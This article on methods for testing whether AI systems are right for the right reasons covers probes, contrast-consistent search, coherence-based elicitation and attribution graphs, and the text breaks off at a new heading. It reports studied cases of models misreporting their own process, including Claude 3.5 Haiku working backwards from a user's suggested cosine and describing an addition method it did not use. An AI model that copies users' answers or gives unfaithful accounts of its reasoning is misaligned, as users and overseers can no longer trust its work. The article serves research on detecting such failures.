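# Testing by internal consistency whether AI systems are right for the right reasons

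## What it means for a system to be right for the right reasons

An AI system is right for the right reasons when its answer is correct and the steps that actually produced the answer support it. A system can also reach a correct answer by taking a shortcut, guessing or copying the user's opinion, and a test that only counts correct answers does not distinguish these from sound reasoning. The difference matters to users because a shortcut that works on one set of questions may fail on the next. Researchers therefore examine what the system computes on the way to its answer. One family of methods, internal-consistency checks, compares a system's internal states (anything it computes between input and output) with one another, without using an answer key.

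A pupil can reduce a fraction correctly by an invalid method, for example by striking out the two sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The same method also correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8. According to Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, it works for no other proper fraction with a two-digit numerator and denominator. A teacher who set only those four fractions would find no errors in the pupil's answers.

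Simple algebra shows how lucky the pupil is. The fraction has the form (10*a* + *b*)/(10*b* + *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are digits. Striking out *b* leaves *a*/*c*, which equals the original fraction only if *c*(9*a* + *b*) = 10*ab*. For 16/64, both sides equal 60. Of the 360 proper fractions of this form with no zero digits, four satisfy the equation. For 12/24, the method gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. The pupil therefore scores 100% on the short test and about 1% on the full set using the same method. People can miss the fault even when they watch it happen. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer who cancelled the sixes in front of engineering students and heard no comment for over a minute and a half.

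Now suppose the teacher asks for the working, and the pupil writes that 16 goes into 16 once and into 64 four times. The argument is valid and the answer is correct, but the argument played no part in how the pupil got the answer. A marker who sees only the sheet of paper can check both the answer and the argument, but cannot tell whether the pupil used the argument to reach the answer.

Sometimes the written working shows that a system reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) describes a system that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and reports 12. Since 80 × 0.2 is 16, two errors have cancelled. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematical answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether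 the written derivation is valid, and calls a right answer with an invalid derivation a silent reasoning failure. This classification depends only on what is written, so it would count the pupil with the tidy explanation as a success.

It is hard to say how common such failures are. Advani reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct answers from three small language models. But other language models judged the reasoning, and a solution counted as flawed if its average step score fell below 0.8, so one wholly wrong step in four was enough. The figure suggests that errors in the working are not rare in small models, but it does not show what produced the answers.

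An example from image recognition is similar to the fractions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two highly accurate classifiers that sorted photographs by content. To recognise horses, one relied on the horse and rider, while the other relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the second classifier's answer changed from car to horse. Researchers have continued to find such shortcuts. For example, *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a dementia classifier that reached nearly 100% accuracy on the silent parts of speech recordings.

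### Having a reason and believing for that reason

The pupil's case lacks what philosophers call the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. The pupil who knows about common factors has a good reason to believe that 16/64 is 1/4, but believes it because of the sixes. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, describes this as the difference between a justified belief and a merely justifiable one. As Bondy and Carter point out in *Well-Founded Belief*, bad reasons do not make a belief false, which is why counting correct answers cannot reveal the fault.

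Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is a well-known test case for what it takes for a belief to rest on a reason. The lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the lawyer believes him innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He then works through the evidence, finds a complicated argument that proves the client innocent of that murder, and sees that the argument is good. But the crimes are so gruesome, and he wants the culprit caught so badly, that he keeps believing this only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, holding that the lawyer does not know his client is innocent of the eighth murder if his belief depends on the cards alone.

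The disagreement reflects two kinds of theory. On causal theories, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason produces or sustains the belief. On doxastic theories, it does so if the person regards the reason as a good one. Applied to AI, the doxastic view would count a system as right for the right reasons if it endorses a good argument for its answer. The definition of sound reasoning given above follows the causal view, because the cards will also determine what the lawyer believes about the next client, however well the lawyer can follow an argument.

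Causation is not quite enough either. In an example of Alvin Plantinga's, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief but is not a reason for it. To exclude such cases, Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, roughly those where an intervention on the reason would change the belief with every other cause set aside. On this account, the early premises of a long inference are not part of the basis for its conclusion, although the conclusion depends on them. An examiner of AI systems faces the same difficulty. If altering an internal state changes the answer, then the state mattered, but it may have mattered only in the way that seeing Sylvia did.

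### What an examiner can inspect

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation. People can't read these numbers directly, so researchers train probes to interpret them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. To build one for truth, researchers take statements they know to be true or false, run them through the model and record the activation *h* at a chosen layer. They then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h* + *b* comes out positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, and try the result on statements they had kept back. If it works, the activation carries information about truth. Whether the model makes any use of that information is a separate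 question. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the activation at the first step of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.787, yet the paper's subtitle describes the signal as diagnostic and not causal. (Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random: AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the correct one the higher score. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.)

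*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that labeling final answers only as right or wrong does not distinguish between kinds of reasoning failure. Training a probe on such labels therefore does not specifically train it to detect the quality of the reasoning.

Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is text that precedes the answer and looks like a record of how the model reached it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that this text need not be faithful to what goes on inside the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced the answer. The same essay describes an experiment in which strings of dots served the same function as a readable chain.

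Which of these an examiner can see depends on the level of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access covers outputs and sometimes the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the examiner change activations as well as read them. Other papers use these terms differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and system prompts but cannot see the internals. It is safer to name what the examiner has: outputs only, probabilities, the chain of thought, or activations and weights. These cannot be neatly ranked from least to most access, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind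 and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models from the public, as Quanta Magazine reports.

### Agreement, coherence and causal route

Internal-consistency checks differ in the relation they test, and the pupil who strikes out sixes does well or badly accordingly.

Agreement holds when several readings of a system give the same answer. With a language model, the readings may come from different layers or from asking the question repeatedly. The pupil answers 1/4 when asked halfway through the work, at the end and again next week. A wrong method also produces agreement if it is stable. Shukla and colleagues similarly warn that sampled chains of thought may agree because they share a misconception.

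Coherence concerns the content of the states, which should obey logic and probability. For instance, the probabilities given to a statement and its negation should sum to one. The probe in contrast-consistent search, the best-known method of this type, is built on this requirement. Our pupil gives 95% to "16/64 equals 1/4" and 5% to its denial, and passes. The pupil still passes if "4 × 16 equals 64" is added to the comparison. The inconsistency appears only when the examiner includes the striking rule itself, because the rule makes 12/24 equal to 1/4 and the pupil knows that 12 is half of 24. The result of a coherence check therefore depends heavily on which statements the examiner chooses to compare.

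To find the causal route, the sequence of internal states that produced the output, an examiner has to change something and see whether the output changes. Say the pupil simplifying 16/64 has written "common factor 16" on scratch paper, and the examiner changes the 16 to an 8 before the pupil writes the last line. A pupil who divides by the common factor will now write 2/8, while one who strikes out the sixes will still write 1/4 because he doesn't use the note. With a neural network, the examiner overwrites an activation and watches the output, which requires the deepest level of access. The experiment only identifies the route, so the examiner must already know from arithmetic that striking out digits is invalid. In fields without such clear rules, specialists may have to review the route and judge whether it is valid.

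### The test among correct answers

A test of whether a system is right for the right reasons has to distinguish sound from unsound reasoning among correct answers. This is harder than distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and it is easy to mistake success at the easier task for success at the harder one.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. It reaches 40 of the correct answers through sound reasoning and the other 20 through a shortcut. For simplicity, assume that every incorrect answer also comes from faulty reasoning. A check then passes or rejects each answer as follows.

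| Answer and reasoning | Number | Check passes | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, sound | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Correct, unsound | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Incorrect, unsound | 40 | 4 | 36 |

The check predicts correctness well. It passes 54 of the 60 correct answers and rejects 36 of the 40 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90. But among the correct answers, it does not distinguish sound answers from unsound ones. It passes nine in ten of each, an AUROC of 0.50, so the unsound share of correct answers is a third both before the check (20 of 60) and after it (18 of 54).

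A subtler mistake is to label all 100 answers in the same table for soundness, as one should, but then score the check on all of them together. The check passes 36 of the 40 sound cases and rejects 38 of the 60 unsound ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.77. This apparent modest success at detecting reasons comes entirely from the incorrect answers.

A check can measure the wrong thing without being badly designed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can predict correctness across many questions just by detecting which questions are hard. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules this out, and the paper's probes could still tell the two apart. But telling right answers from wrong ones is easier than telling valid from invalid reasoning when the answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that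 a probe for valid reasoning fell below 50% accuracy on solutions that combined a valid answer with invalid reasoning.

Running the test requires knowing beforehand which correct answers are unsound, and one way to know is to plant a shortcut in the training data. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, describes two networks trained on images of handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner. The colour matched the digit in one network's training images and was random in the other's. On images with matching colours, the networks were 99.6% and 98.1% accurate, respectively. On images with random colours, the accuracy of the network trained on matching colours fell to 46.1%. The researchers then used the images with matching colours to estimate how much each pixel mattered to a network's decision. The most important pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of cases for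 the network trained on random colours, and in 4.8% for the one trained on matching colours. The check therefore distinguished the sound network from the unsound one where nearly every answer was correct, though it compared inputs rather than internal states. It would be a poor guide to whether a single answer was sound, since even the sound network's most important pixel lay off the digit about three times in ten.

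## The view that coherent internal states are a sign of knowledge

The researchers who coloured the corners of digit images could test their check because they had planted the shortcut and knew every right answer. Someone examining an advanced system may know neither the shortcut nor the right answers. If the system produces a proof too long for any mathematician to follow, nobody has a known answer to compare it with. But mathematicians still know that the theorem and its negation cannot both be true, and they can check whether the system's internal states are consistent with that rule.

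Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave this idea its best-known form. They note that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. But truth is a useful feature for many tasks, so a model is likely to develop some internal representation of it, whatever it writes. Their example is an AI system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players have reasons to lie to one another. The system's messages might be false while its activations still encode that they are false.

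A clear-cut statement and its negation have opposite truth values, even though they are alike in many other ways. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both mention a city, concern geography, and are about equally long, but only the first is true. Burns and colleagues argue that few features other than truth are likely to satisfy such consistency properties in a language model. If so, a signal in the model's activations that obeys the rules of logic across many unrelated questions is probably the model's representation of truth, and an examiner can find it without knowing any of the answers.

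The argument can be extended to reasons. An unsound method tends to conflict with something else the system accepts. For example, striking out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4, which conflicts with the fact that 12 is half of 24. A system that stayed coherent over a wide enough range of statements could use few such methods. This claim is much stronger than the one Burns and colleagues tested, since their method uses only the logical relation between a "Yes" and a "No" answer to the same question.

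### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe with rules of logic in place of true-or-false labels. Researchers first turn each question into a contrast pair. For example, they write two texts for "Are cats mammals?", one with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one with the answer "No" (*x*⁻). They run both texts through the model and record an activation for each. One text must be true and the other false, but the procedure uses no information about which is which.

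The two activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and a probe could separate them by that word alone. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. This removes what the texts in each group have in common. The difference between true and false texts should remain, because in a balanced set of questions only half of the texts in each group are true.

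The probe then converts each normalised activation *h* into a probability, *p* = σ(*w·h* + *b*), where σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If the probe gives 0.5 to both, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25, so a probe can't reach a perfect score by giving 0.5 to everything. The first term likewise prevents it from doing so by giving 0 to everything. To answer a question, the researchers average *p*(*x*⁺)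 and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). In the first example this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The loss is zero for probabilities of 1 and 0, and also for 0 and 1, so a probe that gets every question wrong can score as well as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues tried both ways of reading the probe's output on the test questions and reported the more accurate one. This requires an answer key, though only to choose between the two readings, and it means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose without a key, using statements joined by "and".

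The experiments covered six language models, including T5, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, and ten datasets with two possible answers per question. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive, sorting news by topic, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. Contrast-consistent search was 71.2% accurate on average across five of the models, excluding T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. Prompting the models for an answer and correcting for any bias towards one option gave 67.2%, while an ordinary probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. T5 alone accounts for more than half of the average gain over prompting, and RoBERTa did slightly worse with contrast-consistent search. Rewording the prompts changed the results of contrast-consistent search less than those of prompting, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 points respectively.

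Two further results support the claim that the probe finds something more general than a quirk of one dataset or a copy of the model's output. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews, where the two answers are "Positive" and "Negative", averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. And when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to carry the truth while its output is false. But the wrong answers did not affect most of the other models, and correct answers placed before the prompt had much the same effect as wrong ones, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

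All of these figures measure whether the probe finds the right answer. A model could classify a review correctly by counting cheerful words, and a probe that recovered the classification would still be scored as correct. Burns and colleagues also say that the method works only if the model can evaluate the truth of a statement and does so, and that it isn't clear when those conditions hold. Later results were less favourable. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports unreliable training on some of nine datasets, and *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports accuracy usually below chance on questions relevant to a long conversation.

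### Agreement across layers

Agreement is simpler than coherence, and an examiner can measure it without training a probe. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, measured agreement between a model's layers as it answers. A language model normally converts the activation of its last layer into probabilities for the next word. Applying the same conversion to an earlier layer shows which answer the model would have given if it had stopped there.

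The score is the share of earlier layers whose answer matches the final layer's. In a model with 32 layers, if 24 of the 31 earlier layers match, the score is 24/31, or 0.77. Before computing the score, the researchers adjusted each layer to give "True" and "False" equally often, because on one dataset the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question was.

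They tested two Llama-2 models and two Mistral models on four true-or-false datasets. BoolQ has questions about a passage, CoinFlip requires the model to track a coin through a series of flips, and PrOntoQA and ProofWriter require three-step deductions. For each question they sampled 40 chains of thought and weighted each chain's vote for its answer by its agreement score. The table gives average accuracy over the four datasets, in per cent.

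| Model | One chain | 40 chains, equal votes | 40 chains, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.6 |

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 per cent, which are the percentage-point differences between the first and last columns. For three of the four models, most of the improvement comes from taking 40 votes instead of one. The agreement score itself adds 0.6 to 1.7 points. A version that weights the layers unequally does better, but it learns the weights from 500 labelled examples and so needs an answer key. Low agreement is also an ambiguous sign, because asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy but lowered agreement.

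One PrOntoQA question illustrates how the agreement score might reflect sound reasoning. It lists rules about invented creatures, states that Polly is a jompus, and asks whether Polly is amenable. In one sampled chain, which scored 0.875, the model correctly infers that jompuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are yumpuses, and yumpuses are not amenable. In another, which scored 0.656, the model uses a rule that isn't in the question, "Jompuses are impuses", and concludes that Polly is amenable. The sound chain scored higher, but it also had the correct answer, so a score that tracked only whether the answer was correct would have ranked the two in the same order.

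The distinction matters a great deal in true-or-false deduction, because an invalid chain will often reach the right answer by luck. Llama-2-7B was 49.0% accurate on PrOntoQA with both equal and weighted votes, which is about chance, so a correct answer from it there is little evidence of sound reasoning. Xie and colleagues validated the score by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. The dataset includes a valid chain for each question, so they could have compared valid and invalid chains among the correct answers instead.

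### Internal coherence maximisation

The models in those experiments are now old and small. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a larger scale, using a method called internal coherence maximisation to help train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The method compares the labels that a model would give to a whole collection of examples, using only the probabilities the model assigns to those labels and not its activations. It therefore tests whether a model's judgements cohere with one another, but gives no direct evidence about the computation behind any one of them.

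The procedure starts with a set of unlabelled claims, for example that a given solution to a maths problem is correct, and looks for the best way to mark each claim true or false. It scores a complete set of labels *D* by the rule

*U*(*D*) = α·*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P* stands for mutual predictability. It is computed by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the other claims with their labels, and adding up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both marked true. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and Wen and colleagues usually start with 50.

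They illustrate the rule with four claims, shown here with their sensible labels: lying is more harmless than honesty (false), honesty is more harmless than lying (true), hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code (false), and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests (true). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other three. Then *P* is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42, there are no contradictions, and *U* is about −21. The reverse labels contain no contradictions either, but they conflict with what the model has learned about the word "harmless", so it might give each of them only 0.6, and *U* would drop to about −102. Contrast-consistent search cannot choose between a set of answers and its reverse, but this rule can do so here because it uses the model's understanding of "harmless".

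Marking all four claims true makes the labels very easy to predict, so the model might give each one a probability of 0.95. The rule counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so *I* is 4 and *U* is about −14, which is still better than the score for the sensible labels. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their algorithm also repairs them directly.

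The algorithm cannot try every possible set of labels, since 1,000 claims allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Instead, it starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the labels so far, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if *U* goes up. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers *U*, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it escape a poor start. The researchers then use the finished labels to fine-tune the model or as examples in its prompt.

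They tested the method with Llama 3.1 models on three main tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging claims that involve common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The table gives accuracy in per cent. The supplied labels for the first two tasks were the correct answers. For Alpaca, each label was the judgement of a single human annotator.

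| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

Wen and colleagues also chose a task at which models are better than people. Human annotators who saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, picked the man's post 60% of the time. The model reached 79.7% with its own coherent labels and 80.5% with correct ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that coherence can bring out knowledge that the human examiners lack. But such a result reveals little about a model's reasons, because a model that relied on crude stereotypes about what men write about could have scored the same.

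For the Claude experiment, the researchers used coherent labels on 5,000 pairs of replies to train a reward model, which grades replies during training. They trained one assistant with this reward model and another with a reward model built on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. Another Anthropic reward model did the final grading, so the comparison depends on how that model scores replies.

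The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

The GSM8K result comes closer than the others to a test of reasoning. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps of each solution as well as the final number, so a solution with the right number but faulty working should have been marked incorrect. The 77.0% therefore partly reflects the quality of the written working, but it covers all the solutions, not only those with the right number.

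### Work on coherence in 2026

In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which components of the method mattered. Simple techniques produced much of the benefit. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between an unaided model and one given many correctly labelled examples. Using the model's answers from one round as examples in the next, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so a good part of the improvement must come from showing the model what kind of task it faces.

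They also found that one of the published results, on TruthfulQA, relied partly on the correct labels. The rule against contradictions required all the false answers to a question to share a label, and the researchers used the correct labels to group those answers. If a model identified London as a false answer to a question about the largest European city without a national government, the rule would label Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg false too. The 90.9% in the table therefore does not come from a fully unsupervised method. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and without the correct labels nobody would have known when to stop.

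The rule for GSM8K gives two solutions to a problem the same label if they reach the same number. That makes sense for checking answers, but the labels cannot mark one solution as sound and another as unsound when both reach the correct number. The rule therefore guarantees that the labels fail the test among correct answers.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied internal coherence maximisation to moral judgements, for which people disagree about the right answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets and found that none of the methods they tried was reliable on them. They tested a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, not the original method. They also warn that such failures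 may go unnoticed in the cases for which people want these methods, because there are no known correct answers to check against.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) examines why coherence should lead to accuracy. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set: the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In one example, people choose sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3. The other four combinations, with mustard or ketchup on the burger and mustard or ketchup on the fries, each have a probability of 0.175. Someone guessing only the burger sauce would do better to guess mustard (0.35) than mayonnaise (0.3), but someone guessing both sauces together should guess mayonnaise for both.

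The more probable a set of answers is, the fewer bits it takes to write down. Mayonnaise twice takes about 1.74 bits, and mustard and ketchup take about 2.51. Coherent answers are compressible in this sense, because a set that follows from a few principles takes fewer bits to describe than a set of unrelated mistakes. Qiu and colleagues relate the search for such a set to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by revising their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit.

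Their main theorem concerns methods that combine a few known answers with a penalty for long descriptions. Such a method has the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy when the probabilities it uses to measure length are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the real answers. They measure coherence with a pretrained language model because it is the best available approximation of that process. The guarantee applies to worst cases, and they point out that the method with the best guarantee may not be the best in practice.

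In the original argument, an examiner could trust a coherent signal because truth obeys logic. Here, that trust depends on how well the pretrained model reflects the world. If its training text contains a widespread, systematic error, answers built on that error may be as compressible as true ones. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise worry that the simple techniques they tested may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

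The paper's experiments are preliminary. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer 100 school maths problems repeatedly, each time showing it its answers to other problems, and its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, which the researchers attribute to sets of answers that were highly coherent but inaccurate. They reduced this collapse by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original behaviour.

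In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths questions, and also deceptive ones that were meant to be wrong but convincing. A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions in a group scored higher on how much they helped the model predict one another. A weak model may therefore be able to use coherence to check work that it cannot understand. Since the deceptive solutions were supposed to reach wrong answers, the experiment does not test whether coherence would also expose a bad argument for a right answer.

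## The view that the causal route to the answer must be traced

A bad argument for a right answer can be consistent with everything else a system accepts. On the causal view, the examiner therefore has to find out which internal states produced the answer, and comparing the states with one another will not show which ones did.

Lehrer's lawyer would pass such a comparison because his good argument fits with everything else he knows, even though he holds his belief because of the cards. Similarly, two AI systems could give the same answers and produce similar probe results even though different internal states led to those answers.

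Agreement between layers is weak evidence on this question because the layers of a language model are not independent. Each layer works on what earlier layers pass to it. If an early layer takes the answer from a cue in the question, later layers may carry it forward, and the agreement score of Xie and colleagues will be high.

Repeated questioning has a similar weakness. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 research plan from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical language model writing about a person who gives the same answer to two forms of a question. The model may have recognised that the question was the same, or the answers may have matched by coincidence. An examiner who has only the two answers can't tell which.

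### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to reach one particular next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic builds one.

The first problem is to find meaningful parts. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read. The researchers therefore replace the blocks with a substitute made of units called features. They train it to reproduce the original blocks' output while keeping few features active at once. The features often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or "a number ending in 5". The substitute for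 Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

Replacing the blocks with the substitute gives a replacement model, which is easier to read but only roughly equivalent to the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest words. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features miss and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

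The nodes of the graph are the words of the prompt, the active features, the correction terms and the candidate next words. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the strength

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active the source is and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the weight of the connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 3. If a feature for naming a capital contributes 2 and nothing else does, the total is 5, and Texas accounts for three-fifths of it. The contributions add up this neatly only because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns.

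Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers delete the nodes that matter least. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. They then group related features by hand.

At this stage the graph is a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model and not the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

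### Case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

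The graph contained the two-step route. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

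They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas sentence, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping these features would not have changed the answer.

The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas, so a sound route and a shortcut both pushed the model towards the right answer. Because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, the swap put the two routes in conflict, and the model's answer followed the two-step route. That is good evidence that the sound route mattered. It doesn't show how much each route contributes without intervention, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California, and some swaps to places that are not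 US states needed stronger activation.

In a second case, the model's account of its route differed from the route itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turned 6 and 9 into "ends in 5". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

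The explanation was unfaithful, but the reasoning may still have been sound. Only one number between 88 and 97 ends in 5, so a close enough estimate and the right last digit together determine the sum. A marker who checked the explanation would have approved a valid method without noticing that the model had used a different one, which was also valid.

The researchers also found the addition-table feature active outside arithmetic problems. When the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped it work out the year, 1995, from the volume number and the journal's founding date. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. The step thus gave the right result on a very different task, unlike a pupil's rule of striking out digits, which fails on most new fractions. This transfer is a reason to regard the step as real addition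 rather than a trick tied to one kind of question.

A third case shows the clearest contrast between sound and unsound routes. The researchers gave the model two problems along with an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. One problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, and the other required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't. The graph showed a real calculation for the square root, but for the cosine the model worked backwards from the user's answer. The user had suggested 4 and the next step was to multiply by 5, so the model wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the reasoning about the cosine always ended at the new suggestion, while the square root stayed correct.

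If a user had suggested the right answer, they would therefore have received a correct answer with plausible working, and the graph could still have shown that the answer was copied. But the researchers built these examples and already suspected what they would find. They warn that an audit would be harder without that suspicion.

The method also fails often. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes. One gap is that the method holds attention fixed, so its graphs can't show why the model moved information from one place to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where 1945 is option B. The graph contains a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model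 picked out 1945, which is what a reader needs to know to judge the model's reasons.

### Checking reasoning steps by their graphs

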